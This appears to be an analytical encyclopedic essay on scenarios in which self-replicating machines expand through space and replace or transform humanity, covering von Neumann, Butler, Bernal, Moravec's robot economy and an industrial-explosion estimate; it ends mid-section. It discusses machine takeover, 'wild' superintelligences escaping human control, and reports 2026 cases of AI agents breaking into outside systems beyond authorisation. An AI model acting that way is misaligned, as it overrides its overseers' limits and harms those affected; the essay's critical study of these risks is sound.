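# Scenarios in which machine intelligence expands through matter and succeeds or transforms humanity

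## The ideas the scenarios rest on

Since the 1970s, a number of roboticists, physicists and philosophers have described futures in which intelligent machines spread beyond Earth and use the matter they find there for their own purposes. The scenarios differ in their physics, and even more in what becomes of people, but most follow the same sequence. Machines first reach human skill at physical and mental work. They then build more machines without human labour and spread to asteroids, planets and eventually other stars, where they turn matter into what they need, usually factories, solar collectors and computers. By the end, humans have either lost their place to machines or become something like machines themselves.

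In the talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) expects robots to surpass people by about the middle of the 21st century. He then describes a small "seed" colony that lands on an asteroid and grows using local material and energy. In his scenario, competing intelligences in space absorb one another's matter until the coarse stuff of nature has become "fine-grained purposeful thought".

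These steps can happen separately. Robots could equal people at every job but never leave Earth because nobody pays to send them. Machinery with little intelligence might copy itself across an asteroid. Machines could fill the solar system whether humans own them, have died out or have turned into them.

### Succession and transformation

In succession, machines replace humanity, and humans die out or no longer influence events. In transformation, humans become something machine-like and continue in that form.

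In the abstract of his talk, Moravec writes that once machines can reason like people, humanity will have "produced a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on one's point of view. Both descriptions can fit the same course of events because "humanity" is ambiguous. If the word means a lineage that hands down knowledge and culture, then machines that humans built and taught can count as its next stage, and humanity has transformed itself. If it means the people alive at the time, what matters is whether any of them are still around afterwards, and a robot that learned from them doesn't count as one of them.

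Transformation in the stricter sense therefore needs a way for actual people to take on the new form. Moravec thinks it will probably be possible to preserve a person while replacing every part of the body and brain with an artificial substitute. People who do this must leave Earth. In space they mix with runaway robot companies (he calls both kinds "Exes") and trade designs until their origins are hard to tell apart. Those who stay behind live on taxes from the robot industries, in "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". They vote and live well but take no part in the growth, which happens elsewhere. By the definitions above, the same scenario is a transformation for the emigrants and a mild succession for everybody else.

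### How a machine can build a copy of itself

Every scenario needs machines that make machines. An old intuition holds that each generation should be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Another worry is that a machine carrying a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both in the late 1940s. His design, which von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, presented in 1948, has three units:

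- A is a constructor. Given a description of any machine, it builds that machine from parts floating around it.
- B is a copier. Given a description, it makes another one, without interpreting it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine in the description and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.

When A + B + C contains a description of A + B + C, the controller's routine produces another A + B + C with its own copy of the description. This avoids the regress because the description covers only the three units and not itself. The machine follows the description once to build the offspring's body and copies it once for the offspring to carry. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the copier's action to the duplication of genetic material, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

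In *Rigorous Theories of Control and Information*, one of his 1949 lectures, von Neumann slightly changed his account of self-reproduction from the previous year by having the constructor use up the description as it read. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that two copies of the description would then leave the parent without one, so three are needed for both parent and offspring to go on reproducing.

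The extension matters at least as much to the scenarios as the basic result. Given an added description of some other machine F, the system reproduces itself and also makes F, following the same logic as a factory that builds both factories and goods. A random change in the description of F alters the product but leaves the offspring able to reproduce, so variation can accumulate. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while above it construction can become "explosive", with each machine producing more capable ones. He guessed that a machine made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach that level, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

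This is a result about logic, and von Neumann acknowledged that he had set a lot aside. He assumed that his machine floats in an unlimited supply of finished parts, and he told his audience that starting there meant one had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also put off dealing with fuel and energy. *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account, notes that the design also lacks any means of self-repair. Von Neumann worked out only one version in detail, on a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, and one machine with its description took up about 200,000 cells. No one ran it on a computer until the simplified version in Pesavento (1995), *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

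A "universal" constructor can build every machine in some class, but it is not guaranteed to belong to that class itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, credits this caution to the researcher Barry McMullin and concludes that closure may be hard to engineer. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and information that a self-replicating system (a set of machines that together can make all the machines in the set) supplies without outside help. Von Neumann's constructor takes ready-made parts from a reservoir, but a real system has to mine and refine materials and machine them into parts, using equipment that it must also be able to make.

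### What doubling does

Suppose that a system with high closure exists, and that each machine adds to the stock at a steady pace. The stock then doubles over and over in the same period, and its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the stock at the start and T is the doubling time. (The fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting all its output also bears von Neumann's name, but that comes from separate work in economics.)

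The descendants of a 100-tonne seed (10⁵ kg) would weigh as much as the planet Mercury (3.3 × 10²³ kg) after about 62 doublings, since the ratio of the two masses is 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or about 2 to the power 61.5. That would take about 62 years if the mass doubled every year, or about 310 years if it doubled every five. There would be little to see for most of that time, because after 31 doublings, halfway through, the machines would weigh some 200 billion tonnes, less than a billionth of the planet's mass.

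The size of the seed has little effect on the schedule, since a seed a thousand times lighter needs only about ten more doublings. Any error in the doubling time, T, scales the whole schedule, so arguments about these scenarios keep returning to the value of T and how long it can stay constant.

The formula leaves out anything that would make T rise. Growth can go no faster than the supply of the scarcest necessary input allows, and even a small imported share becomes enormous. A system that made 99.9 percent of its own mass would still need 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg from outside by the time it had matched Mercury's mass. Energy and heat also limit growth. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes roughly 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the sunlight that falls on the planet would need over 300,000 years to supply it. The machines could keep to the 62-year schedule only if they put most of their collectors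 elsewhere around the Sun, and they would also have to radiate away the waste heat from everything they do.

Distance also limits growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually too slow to sustain exponential growth. This matters little within the solar system, which light crosses in hours, but between stars it is the main constraint.

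Copying errors can also accumulate. If 99 percent of copies were sound and every flaw were inherited, only about 54 percent of lines of descent would be free of flaws after 62 generations. Von Neumann thought organisms cope because they work around their faults, whereas the computers of his day stopped at the first one.

The last omission is demand. Some person or machine has to want a planet's worth of machinery and keep wanting it through every doubling.

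### Bits, operations and the Landauer limit

Several of the scenarios end with matter doing as much computation as physics allows, a limit described using bits and operations per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two alternatives. Operations per second are the number of elementary steps a computer carries out each second. In his 1994 talk, Moravec extrapolated from the retina and estimated that the whole human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹³ computations per second.

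The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. That is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and a hundredth of that at 3 degrees above absolute zero. Von Neumann gave the same room-temperature figure in 1949 for any elementary act of information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer's *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* argued more narrowly that heat is unavoidable where a step has no single-valued inverse, meaning that the input cannot be recovered from the output. In principle, a computer that never discarded its inputs would escape the limit. An essay in *Inference* (2019) describes Landauer's link between logic and heat as a speculation, while Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Landauer Limit* (2026) reports experimental confirmations in the 2010s.

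The thermodynamic limit is far below the energy that any existing computer or brain uses. If each of Moravec's 10¹³ computations per second erased a hundred bits, matching the brain's computing at room temperature would need about three millionths of a watt. Von Neumann estimated that the brain uses 25 watts, and he calculated that a neuron uses about 10¹¹ times the thermodynamic minimum for each binary act. Writers who expect matter to support vastly more thought are counting on narrowing that gap. Von Neumann did not know what caused it, but he suspected that the extra energy makes neurons more reliable. If so, part of the gap may never close.

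### Butler and Bernal

The ideas that machines could succeed humanity or transform it are both older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, with human use taking the place of natural selection. He argues that people are building their own successors in "the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves.

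Butler predicts that machines will keep humans as humans keep horses and dogs. He thinks humans will probably be better off, since the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and above all breed them. He grants that machines might one day develop reproductive organs, but he expects that to be far off. He predicts kind treatment because the machines will depend on human labour, a dependence that a self-replicating system would remove. Butler is at least half joking, but he ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

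In 1929 J. D. Bernal, a young Cambridge scientist, proposed in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that people would settle space and transform themselves by mechanising their bodies. He gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* quotes his design for the new body, a short rigid cylinder that holds the brain and its nerve connections. Bernal thought the two projects suited each other because conditions in space favour a mechanised human over one who needs large supplies of oxygen and food.

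Bernal doubted that everyone would go. He observed that more fish stayed in the sea than ever came out of it, and imagined scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, drawing away from the rest. For the time being, they were held back because science recruited its talent from the whole population and scientists felt they belonged to humanity. Bernal expected both ties to weaken. He thought the result could be seen in two ways, as Moravec would 65 years later. Either a new species leaves humanity behind, or "the humanity that counts" changes together and leaves behind those "too stupid or too stubborn to change".

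The second description depends on a decision about who counts as humanity, which the word "transformation" can hide. Bernal wrote that there may not be room for both kinds on one world, and that the better organised beings might then have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. He also described a gentler arrangement, in which the better organised beings move into space and the old mankind keeps the Earth, perhaps as a human zoo managed so skilfully that its inhabitants never notice.

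## Moravec's robot economy and its escape into space

Moravec's scenario began as a complaint about slow computers. In the 1970s he was at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trying to get a vehicle to steer around obstacles using a television camera, and his programs took several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) blamed the hardware, estimating that laboratory computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match a nervous system at tasks like seeing. He thought engineers could close the gap in about ten years.

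Moravec argued that machines as clever as people would cost less to build and keep, and could work on improving their own design. He also thought they would suit space much better. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) compares the forty billion dollars that the Apollo programme spent on putting people on the Moon with the one billion that it cost to land the Viking machines on Mars. Every person in space needs air, pressure and shielding, so the communities with the fewest people per machine would grow fastest. Moravec imagined robot factories in the asteroids that would mine ore, make parts and assemble more robots. Growth would be exponential as long as the robots multiplied faster than they wore out, and in the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

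In the 1978 scenario, humans have neither a pension nor an Earth reserved for them. Moravec offered the consolation that machines would keep the information in human minds and genes, and could recreate a human community if the occasion arose. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), people keep the Earth as a nature preserve, with a subsidy from space. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) added the economics and politics, which Moravec repeated almost unchanged in the 1994 talk.

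### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's dates depend on how much computing a brain does. He started from the retina because biologists understood its circuits and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, goes through the calculation in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to find one edge or movement, so

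10⁶ patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The retina's 1,000 MIPS comes from comparing systems that do similar work. Extending the estimate to the whole brain assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that efficient programs imitate what groups of a thousand or so neurons do together. Moravec conceded that his whole-brain figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one.

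Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose about tenfold each decade. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1970s he compared switching in neurons with switching in circuits and got roughly 1 million MIPS. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 million. Ten years later, for *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million.

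Moravec's 1994 talk also gives a human-level robot a computer of 30 million MIPS, three times the power he then attributed to the brain. *The Age of Robots* gives the same robot 3 million MIPS, which is probably a slip, because it is less than the text's own figure for the brain.

Moravec's change from neurons to volume made a large difference. With the counts he gave in 1998, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by neurons yields only 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that volumes of such different tissue are not comparable, and that the flat, highly optimised retina may be a poor guide to the cortex. He concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, although the neuron ratio he cited would make it too large. His own rough count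 of signals between columns of cells in the cortex came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should have maximised computing per volume. He accepted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than average brain tissue, and said he would use another structure if he had software to compare it with. The Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* quotes a version of his argument that scales by weight. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of processing circuitry, giving an estimate that rounds to the same 100 million MIPS.

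Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, used chess as one other check. He rated the special chips in IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before, at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the comparison is weak support.

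These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. If computer power per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec found it did in the 1990s, even a hundredfold error in either direction moves the forecast date by less than seven years.

### Four generations of universal robots

Moravec thought robots would reach human-level intelligence by repeating the evolution of animal minds, not by being programmed from scratch. He expected this to take four steps of about a decade each, with each step needing twenty to fifty times the computing power of the one before. It would happen in universal robots, mass-produced machines that would run programs for physical tasks as a personal computer runs programs for processing data.

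| Generation and new ability | Animal equivalent | Dates in 1994 | MIPS in 1994 | Start in the 1998–2000 versions | MIPS in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sees, moves and handles objects under fixed programs | Reptile | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 2010 | 5,000 |
| 2. Learns from reward and punishment | Small mammal | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | About 2020 | 100,000 |
| 3. Rehearses actions in a simulated world | Monkey | 2020–2030 | 1 million | About 2030 | 5 million |
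| 4. Reasons about the simulation | Human | 2030–2040 | 30 million | About 2040 | 100 million |

In 1991 Moravec explained most of this with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a kitchen that is slightly too small. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow every time it chops the beef, and its owner must move the robot or ask the software company for a fix. A second-generation robot's program has alternatives at every step, such as chopping with the left or right hand, and gives each a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weight of the alternative the robot just chose and a job done well raises it, so after a few evenings of collisions the robot changes hands. A third-generation robot makes the same mistakes in simulation beforehand and cooks the real dinner properly the first time.

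The fourth generation adds a reasoning program to the simulator. If someone mentions that the bathtub water is running, the robot works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. Its owner can also give it very general goals, such as "earn a living" or "make more robots".

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) reviews his predictions of when machines would reach humanlike performance, a date that kept moving later. In 1978 he thought a crash programme could achieve it in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected it to take forty years, on a computer costing ten thousand dollars. In 1998 he still expected it to take forty years, but on a computer costing one thousand dollars. He admitted that the mobile household robots he had hoped for had not appeared, and suggested that his timetable was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long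 run".

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) also explains why robots had not become common. Companies in the 1980s and 1990s sold robots for cleaning, transport and security patrols, but a specialist had to program their routes, and customers lost interest when they learned what each route change cost. Customers also returned robots that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. A robot had to run for about six months between missteps before customers would keep it.

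### The record in 2026

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In 2004 he expected that by about 2030 a thousand-dollar computer would reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second, which was his figure for the brain. A current AI server does about 30 PFLOP/s at 8-bit precision, or 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, 300 times that figure. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a thousand dollars buys on the order of 10¹⁴ operations a second.

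But the two kinds of operation are not equivalent. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, whereas the instructions behind a MIPS rating work on larger numbers and also fetch, compare and branch. The server reaches its full speed only on large blocks of multiplication and addition. It also has only about one terabyte of fast memory, far too little by Moravec's standards. He held that a well-balanced machine, like a brain, has about one megabyte for each MIPS, which would mean 100 terabytes.

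The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005, but nothing humanlike ran on it, which suggests that computing power is not enough by itself. The economist Robin Hanson had already questioned the link between computing power and progress in AI in 1998. Moravec blamed AI's slow progress on budgets, because researchers had moved to ever cheaper machines between the 1960s and 1990 and stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hanson asked why, in that case, the field didn't dismiss most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. He also pointed out that many researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge rather than speed.

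Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations achieve full AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have powerful enough machines by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through the trial and error by then. By his account, then, computing power determines how soon AI arrives only if enough people are working on everything else. He was still closer to the truth than his Stanford adviser John McCarthy, who believed that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough and that only the right ideas were missing.

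Robots are well behind Moravec's schedule. In 1998 he predicted small home vacuum robots for the mass market by 2005, and iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002, but early Roombas bounced around a room without a map. The cleaner that Moravec (1998) designed in *Universal Robots* had a triangle of cameras on each of its four sides and a 1,000 MIPS computer that maintained a three-dimensional map of the house. He thought that, perhaps by 2010, its descendants would be as big as people and able to do almost any simple chore.

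No company sells a machine like that in large numbers in late 2026. Factories run more than four million industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that repeat one task. Warehouses use mobile robots, over a million at Amazon alone by 2025, mainly to carry goods across floors laid out for them. Humanoids, the closest thing to a universal robot, are much rarer. Manufacturers shipped somewhat over ten thousand in 2025, many to laboratories and companies testing them. The better ones walk reliably, carry boxes, sort parcels and load parts into machines, and some can follow spoken instructions with objects they have not met before. In homes they are slow, sometimes depend on a remote human operator, and fall far short of working six months between missteps.

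Progress also came in a different order than Moravec expected. He thought perception and movement were the hard part and that robotics would add reasoning to them last. Instead, programs that reason and converse arrived first, in data centres, and engineers are now fitting them to bodies that still handle objects less well than his first generation was supposed to. In 1991 he listed neural networks among the "fads" that produce a neat demonstration and then stall on real problems, but today's systems rely on them. Other parts of his account were accurate. Robot makers now rehearse walking and grasping in simulation before trying them on a real machine, roughly in the decade he gave in 1994. In 1998 he also described factories training software on huge computers and copying the result into thousands of robots, which is now standard practice.

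### Everybody retires

Suppose the robots arrive late, take over food production and manufacturing, and nearly everyone ends up amusing other people for a living. Moravec argued that people who sell services depend on customers who earn their money in the basic industries, and robots do not spend wages on entertainment. As human workers disappear from those industries, money stops flowing back to the people who sell services. Prices fall, but incomes fall too, and in what he called the ridiculous extreme, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can buy.

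Owners would keep collecting and spending profits, so in 1993 Moravec compared the more likely result to feudal society, with shareholders as lords, robots as serfs and everyone else competing to serve the lords. He did not think a majority with free time and a vote would put up with it. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, the head of automation at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give all citizens stock in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec favoured expanding the American social security system, which already transfers money from workers to retired people. Taxes on robot companies would add to its funds, and voters would gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth".

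Moravec gave two examples of people living contentedly on other people's work. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers filled the role of automation and oil money supported the citizens. In Switzerland most people worked, but comfortably, and Italian immigrants did the unpleasant jobs. The Gulf comparison leaves out that citizens there, or at least their rulers, kept control of the oil, the police and the army. In Moravec's robot economy, companies do all the work, including the policing, and people keep little except the vote.

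Hanson had complained that Moravec was "sloppier in his economics and political science than in his physics", a remark Moravec quoted in a mailing-list message in July 1993. The scheme does depend on a doubtful assumption that companies would get their income mostly from human customers, who would therefore have a say in what the companies became. Companies can also sell to one another. A mine can supply a smelter that supplies a robot factory that supplies the mine, and if the circuit keeps growing, it needs no human buyer. Moravec's own space economy works this way. If companies on Earth did the same, human demand would be a weak means of control, and the pension would depend on taxes alone.

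Moravec expected poorer countries to attract automated industry with lower taxes, since companies would no longer need a trained population. He also expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away, and concluded that they would learn to keep taxes modest. This competition could push the pension well below what the economy could afford, unless governments agreed on a common rate.

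Moravec added to the problem by predicting that companies would study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers are also the voters who set the tax rate and write the law, so companies could presumably persuade them to cut taxes.

### Law inside the company

Moravec's main safeguard against all this was to change the companies' goals. He pictured a robot company's mind as having powerful reasoning and simulation modules that make plans, and much simpler modules, like the rewards and punishments in the second-generation robot, that decide which outcomes are desirable. Voters would control the simpler modules by requiring every company to contain something like the Three Laws of Robotics, which bind robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Moravec thought this might extend to the whole of corporate law, with human rights and anti-trust provisions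 and weights for resolving conflicts.

Moravec wrote that companies built like this would have no desire to cheat, but might sometimes find "creative interpretations of the laws", so the laws would need a period of tuning. If a rogue company appeared, police clauses would make all the other companies boycott it or suppress it by force. Anti-trust clauses would break up any company that grew too large, and other clauses would limit the powers that companies may sell to people. He had few qualms about denying the vote to machines more intelligent than their masters, arguing that a designer can build a robot to enjoy its role.

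He had been less confident two years earlier in *The Universal Robot*, where he wrote that such perfect slaves would make more and more of their own decisions and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". He never explained why building the law into them would prevent this.

AI agents, programs built on language models to carry out long tasks on computers, provide the closest thing to a test. Their developers train them to follow instructions and stay within limits. In 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which agents under evaluation had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations, well beyond what anyone had authorised. Faulty test set-ups contributed to some of these cases, which makes it hard to tell disobedience from confusion. Even so, the rule these agents failed to follow, to stay inside the test, is far simpler than the whole of corporate law.

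The behaviour of these agents suggests that Moravec's design is hard to achieve, but it does not refute the design, because the agents lack the two-part minds he described. Training a language model shapes its skills and inclinations together in one network, and nobody can find a rule on human rights in that network and check its wording. Engineers do not yet know how to build a highly capable mind with a separate, readable set of values, so a legislature could not currently mandate his arrangement.

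The police clauses also look doubtful because companies that run on copies of the same software are likely to share the same faults, so the police may fail in the same situation as the outlaw. In one of the 2026 cases, hundreds of agents took part together. Breaking up large companies would not help unless their successors ran on different software.

In Moravec's favour, people detected and stopped these breaches, and he had expected early mistakes. But tuning works only while supervisors can recognise a violation and survive it. In his scenario, the companies do superhuman research and their human supervisors have already retired.

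### Why the companies leave, and who goes with them

In Moravec's scenario, robots would make ordinary goods so cheaply that companies would earn little profit from them. To pay their taxes, companies would have to keep inventing new products for increasingly jaded customers, which would require enormous research projects. He expected voters to put high taxes on large and dangerous facilities on Earth. Companies would then have good reason to do their research in space, to avoid those taxes and stay competitive.

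Space also suits the work because sunlight is plentiful and the vacuum, though deadly to people, does not harm mechanical or electronic equipment. Companies there could build very large structures, use extreme energies and keep dangerous organisms at a safe distance. The seed colony on its asteroid becomes a research division and radios its designs home to the parent company, which tells it what customers want. The Moon might be off limits, particularly to companies that would change how it looks.

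When the parent company fails, its division loses both its owner and its reason to care about Earth. In a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The division still contains its corporate law, but with no people nearby and no taxes to pay, it seldom meets a situation to which the law applies. It continues to redesign itself without any voters to guide the changes.

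This is hard to reconcile with his description of companies on Earth as "happy to die to ensure their legality". If the law built into them is that strong, voters could add a clause that closes down any division whose parent goes bankrupt, and no company would ever run wild. But if orphaned divisions would evade or delete such a clause, it is difficult to see why anyone should trust the companies that stay on Earth, since they also redesign themselves.

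No such clause would stop the other emigrants, because Moravec wanted them to be free of the law. He worried about people who turn themselves into machines, since they would have no corporate law built in and could grow into something very dangerous. A ban would drive the practice underground and end in ugly confrontations. Without restrictions, transformed humans could "routinely trample the planet", whether or not they meant to. His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their legal standing as a human being, and with it their income, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth.

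In exchange they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom once they got there. Moravec thought voters might allow a small hedge, in which a bolder copy of a person leaves while another copy, its psychology adjusted to prefer staying, remains behind. All of this requires a way to transfer a mind to a machine, and he had been describing an operation to do this since 1978.

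The compromise assumes that a government can tell when somebody has crossed the line. Moravec himself said there were "many subtle routes" to such a transformation. A person might replace parts of the brain one at a time, each for a sound medical reason, without taking a step that looked like emigration. The law also gives ambitious people a motive to hide how much they have changed, because the penalty is exile.

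### How Exes live

Moravec compared the society of the Exes, who are former humans and companies, to pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures might be as large as planets. Some Exes defend a territory near the Sun or among the comets, and others leave for nearby stars. Some are parasites, many of which began as components of larger beings.

Exes seldom reproduce as animals do, and instead improve themselves continually. They can change material while keeping a design that works, as radios kept the same basic circuit when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But they cannot foresee everything, least of all the behaviour of more complex beings. An Ex that makes one very bad choice, or too many slightly bad ones, perishes, so Exes are still subject to natural selection.

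Exes absorb one another because space, material and energy near the Sun are limited, and an Ex that falls behind holds resources that a more advanced neighbour could use better. The neighbour takes them, along with any thoughts worth keeping. Moravec warned that this might be the routine fate of humans "who dally too long on slow Earth" before they emigrate. A few might escape to deep space, like hatchling turtles running for the sea under a flock of birds, and others might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance.

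He nevertheless expected the Exes to be mostly peaceful. He told *Wired* that fighting wastes energy and that a third party can eat the pieces. In the 1994 talk he added that reputation would discourage cheating. A person can maintain relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, and beings that live indefinitely would keep meeting again, so cheats would soon run out of partners. He also thought each Ex would keep a constitution, a set of general principles that it would rarely change even while redesigning everything else. Former companies might retain much of corporate law in theirs, and former humans would probably stay decent, since few people would choose to become psychopaths.

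The argument from reputation works best among equals. An Ex loses something when a useful trading partner refuses to deal with it, but it loses much less by absorbing a newcomer who has nothing to sell and no allies to object. A recent emigrant from Earth could easily be in that position. Reputation would protect such a newcomer only if other Exes cared how their neighbours treat the weak, and Moravec gave no reason why selection would favour that. Constitutions also evolve in his account. The more effective ones spread and the others die out, so an Ex that starts out decent by human standards may have descendants that are not.

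### Whether Earth stays protected

Moravec knew that the Exes might threaten Earth. He suggested that voters could extend the police clauses in corporate law to cover planetary defence, so that the companies still loyal to Earth would protect it together.

Moravec described the space frontier as less restricted and more competitive than Earth's "tame economy", and expected it to develop faster. The taxes and laws that make Earth pleasant also slow down its defenders, so the Exes could outgrow them. Suppose, for illustration, that industry on Earth doubles every ten years and industry among the Exes every two. If they start out equal, the Exes' industry is about 65,000 times larger after forty years.

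Loyal companies would also have divisions in space, where they could grow faster than anything on Earth. But those divisions would have to send designs to Earth, earn money for their parents' taxes and obey a law that forbids many of the things their rivals do. They could keep up only if the rules slowed them very little. Earth might also be left alone because nobody wants it. Its gravity makes its material hard to remove, its air interferes with machinery, and the solar system has thousands of asteroids without either drawback. This might protect Earth for a long time, but not once the Exes have taken everything else in the solar system.

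By 2000 Moravec no longer presented the arrangement as permanent. He wrote that people could probably create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humanity "for a while", as some grown children look after elderly parents. This would take advance planning and diligent maintenance. He thought the future belonged to "wild" superintelligences, free of human constraints. This did not trouble him much, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and believed people should bow out when they could no longer contribute. The pension, the law and the planetary defence would give the original humans a comfortable old age "before we fade away".

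## An automated economy that doubles every year

Moravec expected robots to take over production on Earth and to multiply even faster in space, but he said little about how fast. Researchers have since tried to estimate the speed from records of what factories own and produce. They call this an industrial explosion, meaning physical growth that accelerates once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. The most detailed estimate is that such an economy could double about once a year with 2017 manufacturing methods. The world economy has recently grown roughly 3 percent a year, a rate at which it doubles every 23 years.

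### From directed workers to very small machines

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar set out the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They start from a world where AI can already do people's mental work, and they expect physical production to catch up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People wear phones or other sensors, software watches what they do and advises them in real time, and former office workers take manual jobs. Davidson and Hadshar multiply a factor of about 2 for more productive workers by 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more manual workers, then round down to a tenfold increase in physical output. This estimate is probably too high. The best firms are ahead partly because they have better workers and equipment, so the first two factors overlap. Ten times the output would also need far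 more steel, electricity and machine time than existing plants can supply.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar picture a self-replicating system spread across many factories, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. They estimate the system's doubling time in two ways.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to compare the value of what factories produce with the value of their physical capital. US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, apparently a slip), so it would take about two years to produce that much new capital. Doubling would be slower than this because factories take time to build and the figure leaves out the cost of labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could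 shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They estimate that doubling would take a year or less.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only the factory time needed to make one robot. Doubling the number of robots also requires doubling the number of factories, and building a factory in weeks instead of a year or two would be very expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would do the design and management cheaply. They trust this method less than the first.

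In both cases, the one-year figure depends on a guess about how much AI management would help. The note's appendix ends with a more cautious estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small objects are quicker to build, and small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of machines with some intelligence might double in days or weeks at the fastest. They also expect costs to fall with experience, so that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. They extend this trend from the 100,000 or so humanoids built so far to the 10¹⁴ that a twentieth of Earth's sunlight could power. At that population, the doubling time would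 be a few hours in their middle estimate and less than a second in their most aggressive one. No factory could work that fast, so the trend must break down at some point.

The animal comparison has a different weakness, which is that animals have low closure. A rat grows quickly because it eats food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's constructor picked finished parts out of a reservoir. Algae come closer to making themselves from raw materials, and the fastest double every couple of hours, but they have no brains and cannot build infrastructure such as power lines. Biology therefore gives little evidence that a complete industrial system could double in days.

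### How the growth rate follows from an input-output table

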